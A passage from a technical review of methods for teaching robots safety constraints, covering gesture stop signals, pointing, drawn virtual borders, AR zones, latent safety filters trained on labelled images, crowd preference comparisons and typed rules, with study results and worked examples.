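The two filters differed more in how they felt to drivers. The smooth filter intervened more often, during 30% of the session compared with 20%, but its average adjustment was smaller (0.18 against 0.31 on the study's scale). Drivers using it felt significantly more in control and found the drive smoother, so operators may prefer frequent small adjustments to less frequent large ones. Unassisted drivers felt most in control, but the difference from the smooth filter was not significant. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter does not compromise the sense of control, which is a little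 too strong because the study may have been too small to detect a modest loss.

Drivers may also have come to depend on the filters. In the last session, when nobody had help, lap times got worse in both groups that had used a filter, while the group that had always driven without one kept improving. The groups' lap times did not differ significantly, but dependence would matter for teaching because an operator who expects the filter to brake may stop braking. A program that learns from the operator's raw commands would then treat that carelessness as a demonstration of safe driving.

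## Gestures, pointing and drawn boundaries

People can also direct a robot without moving it. They can raise a palm to stop the arm, point at a laptop it must avoid, or draw a line on a map to close off part of a room. A stop signal has to work at once, pointing has to be accurate to a few centimetres, and a boundary may have to stay correct for months.

### How a robot recognises a hand signal

Bieńkowski and Kaczmarek (2026), in *Recognition, Stabilization, and Command-Mapping Algorithms for Contactless Hand-Gesture Control*, describe a system that controls a small industrial arm with 13 hand signs. It works in five steps:

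1. A standard program, MediaPipe, finds 21 points on the hand in each camera picture, such as the wrist, knuckles and fingertips.
2. The system moves the wrist to the origin, scales the hand to a standard size, mirrors left hands and turns the hand to a standard direction. A sign then gives similar numbers wherever the person makes it.
3. A small neural network takes the 63 coordinates and picks one of the 13 signs.
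4. A filter looks at the latest signs, one every 0.1 s, and discards any that appear too briefly.
5. A set of rules turns changes of sign into commands. One hand selects the type of command and the other gives it.

The filter is needed because a hand changing from one sign to another passes through shapes that resemble other signs. The filter adds a delay of about 0.3 s.

On test images, the network recognised an average of 99.46% of the examples of each sign. With the real system, 97.2% of 180 movement commands succeeded, but only 86.7% of 90 commands to run a program did. Operator errors caused all 12 failures to run a program, mostly in long sequences of signs. A stop command should therefore be a single sign that operators can make under pressure without having to recall it.

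The movement test also shows that the arm can stop late even when the system recognises the stop command. The operator commanded moves of 10 mm at a maximum of 1 mm/s, and the arm went 2.42 mm too far on average. At that speed, the extra travel takes at least 2.4 s, and the filter accounts for only 0.3 s of it. Bieńkowski and Kaczmarek suspect that the arm was finishing 1 mm steps already in a queue, which holds up to three. A stop command must cancel any steps left in such a queue.

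Other systems also perform worse live than on recorded data. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that a system combining touch and motion sensors scored 95.60% on recorded data and 83.92% live. The score, F1, counts both missed and false detections. Most of the live errors were delays, which included the time people took to react and to reach the moving robot.

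### Missed stops and false stops

A recognition program can miss a real stop gesture or detect one that nobody made. Requiring the gesture to appear in several images in a row reduces false stops, but it delays real stops and makes the program more likely to miss a real gesture.

Suppose the program analyses 15 pictures a second. It detects a stop sign in 95% of the pictures that contain one and wrongly detects one in 1% of the pictures that don't, and all errors are independent.

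| Matching pictures needed | Time they take | False stops per hour | Real sign recognised at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 s | 540 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.13 s | 5.4 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.20 s | 0.05 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.67 s | Practically none | 60% |

On these figures, a third picture would remove 99% of the remaining false stops and add 0.07 s if errors were independent, but in practice they cluster. A hand that moves slowly through an open-palm shape can produce several false signs in a row, and a sleeve or a box can hide a real sign for seconds.

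For this reason, Goonetilleke and Khalid (2026), in *Predictive fatigue-aware human-robot collaboration*, treat the stop sign differently from the others. Their system, which also runs at about 15 pictures a second, needs two matching pictures to recognize "stop" and ten to recognize any other sign. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 7 cm during two pictures and 33 cm during ten.

Two of their other filters are less suitable for stop commands. When the fingertips move fast, the system keeps using the last steady image of the hand until they slow down. When the network is less than 70% confident, the previous command stays in effect. Both filters prevent accidental commands, but an alarmed person may well throw up a hand or wave it, and the arm could keep moving until the hand is still. Slowing the arm would be safer when the network has low confidence about a possible stop gesture.

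False stops also slow production. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) estimates the delay a laser scanner would cause, using recordings from the production of ten motors with workers nearby. Stopping the robot whenever anything came within 20 cm of the table would have lengthened production by 23%. A missed stop is usually much worse, though. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) rates the risk from an unrecognised stop request as high and the risk from an accidental stop as low.

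### Why a gesture should not be the only way to stop a robot

Goonetilleke and Khalid's network recognised all 104 stop signs in its test, but a network with a true miss rate of 2.8% would still do that 5% of the time. The test signs also came from one operator in one session, so the miss rate for other people could be higher.

*Hand Gesture Recognition for Collaborative Robots Using Lightweight Deep Learning* (2025) reports 93.5% accuracy across its hand signs, and a 92.3% success rate when a small, homogeneous group of users directed a robot arm to pick up and place objects. It does not report accuracy for the stop sign separately, so the overall error rate of 6.5% is only a rough guide to how often such a system would miss a stop command.

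A worker at the shared bench who signals "stop" four times a shift for 220 shifts a year would give the signal 880 times. At Bieńkowski and Kaczmarek's average miss rate on test images, 0.54%, the robot would miss about five of those signals. It would miss about 25 at a rate of 2.8% and about 57 at 6.5%.

If a physical stop button fails once in 1,000 uses, independently of the camera, the two would fail together about once in 17 years even at the highest of these miss rates. But if the button's signal passes through the same computer as the camera's, a single crash can disable both. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* recommends several ways to request a stop, at least one of which is safety-rated and independent of the user interface. Bieńkowski and Kaczmarek keep the emergency stop on separate hardware that overrides every gesture. Goonetilleke and Khalid state that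 their stop sign is not a certified safety function.

Another option is to reverse the signal, so that the robot moves only while it detects a "go" sign. If the camera loses the hand, the robot stops. Bieńkowski and Kaczmarek's movement commands work this way, apart from the queue. But someone has to hold the sign up, and prolonged gesturing is tiring. Fatigue contributed to 12.5% of the failed tasks in the 2025 study.

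Like a stop button, a stop gesture leaves the robot's constraint unchanged. A program could save the arm's position as an unsafe example, but it would have to correct for the person's reaction time, as with a takeover, and also for the delay in recognizing the gesture.

### Pointing at an object

A person can point to show the robot which object a rule is about. The program typically extends a line from the arm or finger until it meets a surface, then selects the object nearest that point. An error of 3 degrees in the angle shifts the point by about 10 cm at a distance of 2 m, and the shift grows with distance.

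*Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) measured average pointing errors of 3.0–3.3 cm with the right hand and 6.4–6.7 cm with the left. With two objects side by side, the program picks the wrong one if the pointing error towards it exceeds half the distance between them. Objects should therefore be more than about 7 cm apart for the right hand and 13 cm for the left. Reliable selection requires wider spacing, because many errors are larger than average.

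In a test with four bolts, left-handed pointing almost always selected the correct bolt at a spacing of 10 cm. As the spacing shrank, the success rate fell to 36% for one bolt and 18% for another. A test with so few objects can make pointing look more accurate than it is. The other two bolts seemed easy to select even at 2 cm, but only because the hand tended to overshoot toward them and the program had few other objects to choose from.

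If the user points at a laptop and the robot selects the notebook beside it, the robot protects the notebook needlessly and leaves the laptop exposed. The robot should highlight the selected object and wait for confirmation before saving a rule. The user must also convey the rule itself, because pointing at a laptop doesn't show whether the robot should avoid touching it or avoid carrying liquids over it.

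### How a virtual border works

Pointing at several places in turn can mark out an area. The most thorough work on this concerns mobile robots such as vacuum cleaners, which navigate with an occupancy grid map. The map divides the floor into small cells and stores the probability that something occupies each one. Sprute (2020), in *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace*, adds forbidden zones to this map by means of virtual borders:

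1. The user marks a chain of points on the floor, and the program joins them with straight lines. The chain can form a closed shape or stay open. If an open chain does not already divide the map, the program extends both ends in a straight line to the map's edge.
2. The user marks one more point, the seed point, on the side that the robot must not enter.
3. Starting from the seed point, the program spreads through neighbouring cells until it reaches the border or a wall, and marks every cell on the way as occupied.
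4. The program saves the new map. The route planner now treats the zone as if a solid object filled it.

The user can repeat the process to add more zones, or mark an area as free again to remove one.

On a map with 2.5 cm cells, a carpet of 2.00 m by 1.25 m covers 80 × 50 = 4,000 cells. A border drawn around the carpet keeps the robot off those cells if the seed point is on the carpet, but confines the robot to them if the seed point is beside it.

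### Tests with markers, a laser pointer and a tablet

In *Virtual Borders*, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2017) asked 15 non-experts to mark a carpet as off-limits to a robot, using three methods. In two of them, participants led the robot around the carpet with visual markers or a laser pointer, and its path became the border. In the third, they walked around the carpet with an augmented-reality tablet and selected points on the floor, while the screen showed the border over the camera image.

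To score accuracy, the researchers divided the area inside both the drawn zone and the true one by the area inside at least one of them. They also had one person practise all three methods on ten other borders.

| Method | Overlap, 15 beginners | Time | Overlap, practised user | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 65.5% | 129 s | 86.6% | 85 s |
| Laser pointer | 66.4% | 112 s | 84.6% | 79 s |
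| Augmented-reality tablet | 68.5% | 40 s | 85.3% | 27 s |

The methods did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the tablet was about three times as fast because its user did not have to wait for the robot. Practice probably explains much of the higher overlap in the last columns, but the areas also differed. Seven of the ten borders were longer than the carpet's, and the same error at the edge lowers the score less when the area is large.

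*This Far, No Further* (2017) introduced the laser pointer method. It attributes the method's 17-second advantage over markers to the trouble participants had guiding the robot with markers.

### Adding a map to draw on

A more obvious method is to draw the border with a finger on the robot's own map. Sprute compared this with the laser pointer and the augmented-reality tablet. Twenty-five people used each method to exclude the carpet, then rated the methods from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The last row comes from a separate experiment, in which one group of 15 used the map and the tablet and another 15 used the laser pointer.

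| | Drawing on a map | Laser pointer | Augmented-reality tablet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from problems | 3.48 | 3.60 | 4.84 |
| Intuitiveness | 3.84 | 4.20 | 4.84 |
| Comfort | 3.96 | 3.76 | 4.88 |
| Feedback | 2.92 | 3.56 | 4.52 |
| Overall pleasantness | 3.44 | 3.72 | 4.88 |
| Preferred by (several answers allowed) | 3 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Average overlap for the carpet | 57.3% | 77.3% | 73.7% |

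The augmented-reality tablet scored significantly higher than the map on all five ratings, while the laser pointer did not score significantly higher than the map on any. People found all three about equally easy to learn. The map's main weakness is that an empty patch of floor has no features to help users find it on the screen. One participant became disoriented using the map and could not draw a correct border.

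The second experiment also included closing off a room, which took only a 70 cm line because walls formed the rest of the boundary. Overlap rose to 97.1% with the laser pointer and 98.2% with the augmented-reality tablet. Users can therefore define a zone more accurately by using walls for as much of its boundary as possible.

Participants made 45 attempts with each method in that experiment. Four failed with the map, four with the laser pointer and one with augmented reality, mainly because participants put the seed point on the wrong side of the boundary. This happened most often when they had to keep a vacuum cleaner within a dirty patch and placed the seed point inside it, which forbade the robot to clean there. Most noticed only afterwards. For a safety constraint, such a mistake would send the robot where it must not go, so the interface should colour the forbidden side and ask the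 user to confirm it.

The laser pointer was accurate but slow. The robot moved at no more than 0.2 m/s, so it needed at least 27 s to cover the 5.4 m to the room. In a further test with one person, each extra metre of border added about 9 s with the laser pointer, 3 s with augmented reality and almost no time with the map. In *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019) made the laser pointer significantly faster by adding fixed cameras, so that the robot no longer had to see every spot of light itself.

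### What an overlap score hides

If someone draws the border 5 cm inside every edge of the 2.5 m² carpet, the zone measures 1.90 m by 1.15 m, or 2.185 m². The robot may therefore drive over the remaining 0.315 m², or 12.6% of the carpet, and the overlap score is 87.4%.

If the border is 5 cm outside every edge instead, the zone measures 2.10 m by 1.35 m, or 2.835 m². The overlap score is almost the same, 88.2%, but the whole carpet is protected. The score therefore does not distinguish the first border, which causes missed violations, from the second, which causes only needless restrictions.

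The beginners' 68.5% with the tablet would correspond to a border about 13 cm too far in on every side, or 16 cm too far out, though their real errors were less regular. Some came from the equipment, because the researchers had aligned the tablet's map with the robot's by hand, which left all the zones slightly rotated. Errors in the robot's estimate of its own position can also shift a zone.

For a safety constraint, a better measure would be the share of the protected area that the zone fails to cover. The program could then expand each zone by a margin based on the errors of real users. A margin of 5 cm would correct the first border in this example, but a beginner might need 15 cm.

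### Zones for robot arms

A robot arm needs three-dimensional zones. Rosen, Rammohan and Jha (2022), in *Learning robot motor skills with mixed reality*, propose having users wear a headset to place and adjust spheres and boxes around the arm. The program turns each shape into a constraint and changes a demonstrated motion just enough to satisfy it. The paper also describes earlier augmented-reality systems that display a learned skill's constraints in the workspace, so that users can edit them when circumstances change. Displaying the constraints is an advantage over pushes and demonstrations, which leave users to guess what the robot has learned.

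However, the proposed zones apply only to the end of the arm. Suppose the user puts a sphere with a 30 cm radius around a vase. The program allows the gripper to be 35 cm from the centre, but a plate that sticks out 10 cm beyond the gripper could then be 5 cm inside the sphere. As with hand guidance, the constraint should cover the whole arm, and also whatever the arm is holding.

The proposal includes no user study, so it does not show whether people can place such zones accurately. Displayed zones could also help people stay out of the arm's way, although some may ignore them.

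### Rules that depend on a zone

Drawn zones can also trigger robot actions. *PRogramAR* (Ikeda and Szafir, 2024) lets users wearing an augmented-reality headset draw three-dimensional zones and write rules such as "If Box 1 is in Zone 1, move Box 1 to Zone 2." They can watch a virtual copy of the robot carry out a rule before the real robot does. A rule turns green when its condition is true and red when it is false.

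The study had 17 users aged 18 to 83, who programmed a robot to fetch and store boxes while they assembled parts. The researchers analysed 16 of them as a group, and half of these had never programmed. After a five-minute video, 11 finished the first task within its time limit, 10 the second and 11 the third. They gave the system a mean usability score of 77.81 out of 100, which is above average. The 83-year-old had help with the first two tasks, then programmed a simplified version of the third alone.

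These tasks concerned where to put boxes rather than safety, but the if-then format suits conditional constraints such as "hot drinks only when the child is out of the room". PRogramAR would need several changes first. It checks only whether objects are inside or outside a zone, and it located the boxes with electronic trackers, which a child would not normally wear. An if-then rule also starts an action when its condition becomes true, whereas a safety constraint has to hold until the action ends, so the arm must respond if the child walks in halfway through the delivery.

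Some of the users' difficulties would matter more in an interface for safety constraints. One person accidentally moved a zone and noticed only later. Five had trouble keeping track of many small rules. After the first task, 11 of the 16 no longer felt they needed the simulation. Such an interface should lock finished zones and require a new simulation after every change.

### What a drawn zone cannot express

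A flat map records only where on the floor the robot may be. It cannot limit how far the robot tilts a cup or how hard it pushes, because both can change while the robot stands in the same place.

A drawn boundary cannot express "slow down near a child" because the child moves. A zone drawn around a play mat protects the child only while the child stays on the mat. The robot needs to detect the child and measure the distance continuously, so the user has to convey a distance and a speed rather than an area.

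Three-dimensional zones add height but share most of these limits. A box drawn above a laptop keeps out a dry sponge as well as a full cup. If someone moves the laptop, the box stays behind and protects an empty space, unless the program attaches the box to the laptop and tracks the laptop's position.

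## Labelling images, clips and situations as safe or unsafe

Almost anyone can look at a picture and tell whether coffee has spilled or a block has fallen over. People can therefore label such outcomes as unsafe, and the robot works out which motions lead to them. Labels are useful for hazards like spills because a zone on a map cannot describe a spill, and few people would want to demonstrate one where it could cause damage, such as over a laptop.

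The robot's task is harder than the person's. Nobody can prevent a spill that is already visible, so a robot that only recognises spills would always react too late.

### How a latent safety filter looks ahead

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) proposed a solution, the latent safety filter, in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. It works in four steps:

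1. A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and learns from recordings how the robot's actions change it. This step needs no labels.
2. People label the images that show a failure. A classifier ℓ learns to be positive for safe latent states and negative for failed ones.
3. The program computes a value V for each latent state. V is the lowest ℓ that the robot will encounter from there on if it acts as safely as it can.
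4. While the robot works, the filter predicts where each command would lead. If V is too low there, the filter substitutes the safest action it has learned.

The third step uses the rule

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

where z is the current latent state and the maximum covers every state z′ that the robot can reach with its next action.

Suppose a robot has to pick up an open bag of sweets:

| State | ℓ | V |
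|---|---|---|
| Bag on the table | +1 | +1 |
| Bag held by its open end | +1 | +1 |
| Bag yanked up by its closed end, sweets still inside | +1 | −1 |
| Sweets on the table | −1 | −1 |

After the yank, sweets will end up on the table whatever the robot does, so V = min(1, −1) = −1 even though the picture still looks harmless. With the bag on the table, the robot can still choose the open end, so V = min(1, max(1, −1)) = 1. The filter therefore lets the robot handle the bag but blocks the yank, without anyone having to label it as dangerous.

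A real latent state has far too many numbers for such a table (544 in one of the simulations), so the program approximates V by trial and error using the world model's predictions. Spills during this practice are only predicted, so they do no harm, but the world model can predict spills only if the recordings it was trained on include some.

In a simulated driving test, the researchers checked the filter against computed correct answers. Using images, the filter missed about 1% of the unsafe states and needlessly restricted about 3% of the safe ones. A version that received the car's exact position missed 5% of the unsafe states and needlessly restricted 1% of the safe ones. The simulator supplied the labels, so these figures don't reflect human labelling errors.

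### Tests with blocks and sweets

In another simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so an ordinary rule against collisions would have been too strict. In one failed run, the value V became negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

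The researchers ran each version 50 times:

| Version | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Filter with a risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Filter with a risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The unfiltered arm had learned its task with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled a block in more than a third of its runs. The two filters with a risk limit estimate the probability of a failure instead of the worst outcome. Tightening their limit mostly stopped the arm from working. The arm did best with the latent safety filter, but still failed in one run out of five.

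In the hardware test, a robot arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. The researchers recorded 1,000 sequences of random movements, 150 lifts without a spill, and 150 lifts with a spill, and labelled the visible failures by hand. They also deliberately trained a bad controller on demonstrations in which the arm lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the Skittles in.

With an unsealed bag, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and in 3 of those it lost a single sweet. If the filter had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 3% of such experiments. A well-trained controller lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it. The filter failed with some stiffer bags that were not in the training data.

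### The abrupt edge of a yes-or-no label

People find it much easier to say whether an image shows a failure than to say how close the robot is to one. But Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives nearly the same output for all safe states, then drops abruptly at the first failed one. V has the same abrupt drop, so the filter can't distinguish a slightly risky action from a safe one until the last moment, when it takes over completely, like the last-resort filter in the racing study.

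The remedy needs no extra labels. During training, the program takes one safe and one failed latent state, picks a random point on the line between them and penalises the classifier if its slope there differs from a chosen value. In a simulation, this reduced the largest jump in ℓ between consecutive steps from an average of 1.2 to 0.17. The program also trains V on both cautious actions and actions that serve the task, because the filter has to evaluate both.

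The team tested the result on the Skittles task, with 60 trials per version:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to the safest action | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts the command, abrupt classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Adjusts the command, smoothed classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but completed no more lifts than the unfiltered controller. With the smoothed classifier, the filter could steer the arm towards a safe grasp. However, the classifier's slope is only an interpolation between safe and failed images, since the labels did not include how close each image was to a spill.

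### Showing the robot a picture of the failure

Each of these filters enforces one fixed constraint, so a new rule requires new labels and more training. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes this need by letting the user show the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid. For a robot that sweeps chocolates across a table with a brush, the picture might show chocolates in the left corner. The filter then treats every state too similar to the picture as a failure. The user can later show a different picture and have the robot collect chocolates in that same corner.

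Two compressed images can be similar in ways unrelated to safety, so an extra network learns which similarities matter. In a simulated driving test, the filter missed 48% of the unsafe states without this network and 8% with it.

Changing the rule takes one picture, but only after a lot of data has been collected and labelled. For the sweeping robot, the world model needed 1,300 recordings. A person drove the robot in 300 of them, and it moved randomly in the rest. The similarity network needed 300 labelled recordings, and setting the threshold took another 4,000 labelled images. The similarity network's labels were based on the positions of the chocolates in the image, so this did not test people's judgement.

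To set the threshold, the program collects pairs of images that count as the same failure and measures how similar they are. It then uses a method called conformal prediction to choose a threshold that is guaranteed to recognise at least a share 1 − α of new failures, if new pairs resemble the old ones. With 19 pairs and α = 0.1, the threshold is the second-lowest similarity. This value of α, the main setting on the real robot, still allows up to one failure in ten to go unrecognised. The guarantee also covers only the comparison of images, not errors in V.

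The researchers recorded 30 sweeps towards regions shown in different pictures, then replayed them with the filter on. The paper's description of the result is unclear, but the chocolates apparently came closer than the threshold less than 2% of the time. AnySafe succeeded more often than three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When a picture showed a region between two of these regions, only AnySafe recognised the danger. AnySafe works only for pictures like those in its training recordings.

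A picture also doesn't fully specify the rule. A picture of chocolates in a corner could mean "no chocolates here", "nothing at all here" or "keep the brush away from here". AnySafe's training fixes the interpretation in advance, because its similarity network compares only where the objects are. If someone showed such a robot a picture of coffee on a keyboard, the network would capture the position of the spill but not that the rule concerns liquids and electronics. Several pictures would narrow the meaning, such as one of coffee on a phone labelled as a failure and one of a dry sponge on a laptop labelled as acceptable.

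### Comparing two clips

Instead of judging one clip, a person can say which of two is safer. This suits matters of degree, such as how gently the arm passes someone's face. The usual way to learn from such answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each clip a score u and assumes that people choose clip 1 over clip 2 with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂))

If two clips score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person chooses the first is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit people's answers.

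Scores rank the clips but do not show which ones are safe, since the safer of two clips may still contain a spill. A few yes-or-no labels can locate the boundary between safe and unsafe clips. If the scores rank 100 clips correctly, seven well-chosen labels are enough, because each one halves the range where the boundary can lie.

Comparisons often come from many people who want different things from a robot. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) ask whether a program can still learn the safety rules these people share. Lin and Brown model each person's score for a clip as a personal part plus a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. Suppose a clip has 10 steps, each adding between −1 and 1 to the personal part. Personal taste can separate two clips by at most 20 points. If K is above 20, everyone prefers any safe clip to any unsafe one, and with unlimited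 comparisons the learned scores will rank them that way too.

The learned scores also reflect the goals of whoever supplied the most data. Lin and Brown prove that a group supplying more than a certain share of the comparisons determines the whole ranking. With ten clips, that share is at most 90%, and a group that supplies ten times as many comparisons as everyone else combined has 91%. The safe clips still rank above the unsafe ones, but a robot that adds these scores to the reward for a new task will also pursue that group's old goals.

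They therefore use the comparisons to learn a set of behaviours that already follow the shared rules, and the robot combines these behaviours to do new tasks. In simulations, this substantially reduced safety violations without an explicit safety reward. Unlike a safety filter, the method does not check each action.

Users could plausibly share one rule for spills and toppled objects, but not for personal space, because people's limits differ widely. Labels about distance should therefore stay separate for each user.

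Annotators can also disagree about outcomes, usually because the image is unclear. If two out of five see a spill, a majority vote labels the image safe and may teach the robot to miss a violation. Checking another camera view or leaving the image out is better.

### Typing the rule

A sentence can express distinctions that a picture leaves ambiguous. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, from August 2026, describes a filter that takes instructions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". One filter handles all the instructions, and the user can change them without retraining it.

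In 50 simulated scenes, an arm had to put a block in a goal area without hitting the objects named in the instruction. With the filter, the arm collided with something in 46% of runs, down from 76%, but it completed the task in only 40%, down from 100%. When the arm wiped a table instead, the filter reduced collisions only from 84% to 72%, and the arm removed 6% of the dirt, down from 62%.

The filter responded to the words in the instruction. In a separate test with two objects, the controller steered the arm at each in turn. The arm touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%. This is a promising start for a method that accepts plain language, but the filter is too unreliable to protect fragile objects or people.

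Typed corrections can also change what the robot pays attention to. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model, GPT-4o, to edit the robot's list of features. Suppose the user types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX then makes up to three changes:

- It adds a feature for the distance to the laptop and writes the code to measure it.
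- It generalises that feature to other electronics, such as a phone.
- It removes features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

Demonstrations then determine how much weight each feature gets. Separating these steps makes sense, because a detour around a laptop doesn't show whether what matters is the laptop, its position or electronics in general.

Twelve people, five of them new to robots, tried FLEX and two alternatives, one that only added features and one that only removed them from a long list. They watched a simulated arm and typed five corrections with each method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding their intent. They also rated it significantly higher for task performance and for avoiding unintended consequences than the method that only added features. Differences in ease of use were not significant.

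The study's test favoured the language model because the researchers chose the preferences, and all of them were common sense, such as keeping coffee away from electronics or a candle away from tissues. FLEX is weaker on personal or unusual preferences, which users have the most reason to explain.

Like the updates from pushes, FLEX produces weights rather than constraints. To turn its feature into a constraint, someone would have to add a limit, such as 30 cm from the nearest electronic device. The typed sentence doesn't include that distance, and FLEX ignores the amount even in a correction such as "stay even further away". A push or a demonstration could supply the distance. Removing an irrelevant feature is harmless for a preference, but it could silently delete a safety constraint, so the robot should ask first.

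### Letting a model do the labelling

Labelling thousands of images is tedious, so it is tempting to have a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, do the work. The language-conditioned filter was meant to lead in this direction, but its authors found the models too unreliable and used distances from the simulator instead. They had tested eleven models on 250 images with a failure and 250 without one. Four of them show the range of results:

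| Model | Failures recognised | Safe images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56% | 95% |
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 91% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 86% | 36% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

Gemini had the highest overall accuracy, at 76%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50% by labelling every image safe, so overall accuracy alone can hide a failure to detect any unsafe images. GPT-5.5 was the best at picking the safer of two images, choosing correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

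Clips of ten images were harder still, and the best model judged only 55% of them correctly. About 68% of the clips contained a failure, so a program that always answered "failure" would have done better. Basic perception is part of the problem, since even Gemini identified the object in the gripper only 74% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but anyone who uses one should first check it against human labels, separately for safe and failed images.

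Suppose a household robot records 10,000 images, of which 100 show a failure. At Gemini's rates, the model would flag 56 of the failures and about 475 safe images. A person who checked only the flagged images would look at about 5% of the total but miss the other 44 failures. Checking the whole clip around each flagged image would recover some of them.

A model also can't determine a user's own limits, such as whether that person minds a robot arm 60 cm from their face, although it can detect that a bottle has fallen. It seems most sensible for models to propose labels for visible outcomes, and for people to check those labels and set their own limits.

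### Labels that come too late

People often notice a failure slightly after it begins. If a camera takes 15 images a second and the annotator marks a spill one second late, 15 images showing spilled sweets on the table get the label "safe".

With a latent safety filter, this may do little harm if the failure is permanent. Spilled sweets stay spilled, so each of those 15 states still leads to an image labelled as a failure, and V is still negative. But when an arm carries a cup over a laptop, it can move away again. If the first second of the crossing counts as safe, the robot may learn that a quick crossing is allowed. Annotators should step through such clips image by image, or leave the uncertain moments unlabelled.

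Some people will only want to label a whole run as failed. *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations* handles such coarse labels by comparing failed runs with successful ones. The program starts by treating every state in a failed run as unsafe. It can exempt a state at a penalty, and it must exempt any state that successful runs also passed through. The parts that occur only in failures therefore remain labelled unsafe. In a simple simulation, this method located an obstacle correctly, but it also made a region with few successful runs look less safe than it was. The method therefore needs successful runs that cover the same areas as the failed ones.

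### Rare failures

A robot that works reasonably well produces few failures to label, and ordinary training then favours a classifier that ignores them. Take the 10,000 images again, with 100 failures, and suppose each wrong answer costs 2 points and each right answer costs nothing. Compare a classifier that always answers "safe" with one that recognises 90 of the failures but also flags 300 safe images:

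| | Always "safe" | Recognises 90 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 100 | 10 |
| Safe images flagged | 0 | 300 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 96.9% |
| Average cost over all images | 0.02 | 0.062 |
| Average cost for safe images plus average cost for failures | 2.00 | 0.26 |

The useless classifier scores better than the useful one on both accuracy and average loss. In the last row, the program averages the loss over each group separately and adds the two averages, as Nakamura and colleagues do in their latent safety filter, and the useful classifier scores much better.

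In this example, averaging the two groups separately makes each failure image count 99 times as much as a safe one, and it magnifies mistakes in the failure labels by the same factor. If an annotator marks ten safe images as failures, those ten make up 9% of the failure group. A person should check the failure labels twice, which is quick because there are so few.

Reweighting also can't add variety. At 15 images a second, 100 failure images amount to less than seven seconds of video, perhaps from a single spill. The classifier might then learn only what that spill looked like on that table. Counting separate spills is more useful than counting images, and it helps to stage some with something easy to clean up, as the Skittles team did 150 times.

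## Comparing effort, errors and preference to choose a channel

Labels suit spills, and drawn boundaries suit parts of a room, but people could teach many constraints through several channels. The choice affects how long the teaching takes, how tiring it is and which mistakes end up in the constraint. In most of the direct comparisons, apart from the tests of forbidden zones, people taught tasks rather than constraints. The findings on effort probably carry over to constraints, since guiding an arm to a position that is too close takes about as much work as guiding it to a useful one. Success rates carry over less well, because a successful demonstration may not show where the safety boundary lies.

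### Hand guidance, joystick and tracked hand

Vanc and colleagues compared three channels on the same robot arm. Eight people aged 24 to 40 physically guided the arm, drove it with a gamepad's joysticks, and drove it by moving a tracked hand. The arm followed the tracked hand while it was closed, so people could open their hand to reposition it without moving the arm. They taught the robot to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe, and wrap a cable around a fixture. Each task had two or three versions, which gave 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed nearly all of them at least three times.

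| | Hand guidance | Joystick | Tracked hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful replays, peg | 88.0% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Successful replays, probe | 83.0% | 80.3% | 72.2% |
| Successful replays, cable | 58.1% | 53.1% | 48.8% |
| Length of demonstration, peg | 17.4 s | 26.1 s | 38.2 s |
| Length of demonstration, probe | 19.5 s | 39.2 s | 41.6 s |
| Length of demonstration, cable | 24.0 s | 65.3 s | 74.8 s |
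| Time per usable demonstration, peg | 20 s | 26 s | 41 s |
| Time per usable demonstration, probe | 23 s | 49 s | 58 s |
| Time per usable demonstration, cable | 41 s | 123 s | 153 s |

The last three rows show the length of a demonstration divided by its success rate. For wrapping the cable by hand guidance, that is 24.0/0.581, or about 41 s. This measure counts a demonstration that works in half its replays as half a usable one, and leaves out the time to reset the board. Even for the peg, where the joystick had the highest success rate, hand guidance took the least time by this measure.

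The time differences are more reliable than the success differences. Each success rate for the cable comes from only 16 demonstrations, so the gap between 58.1% and 48.8% amounts to about one and a half demonstrations. The joystick, by contrast, took almost three times as long as hand guidance.

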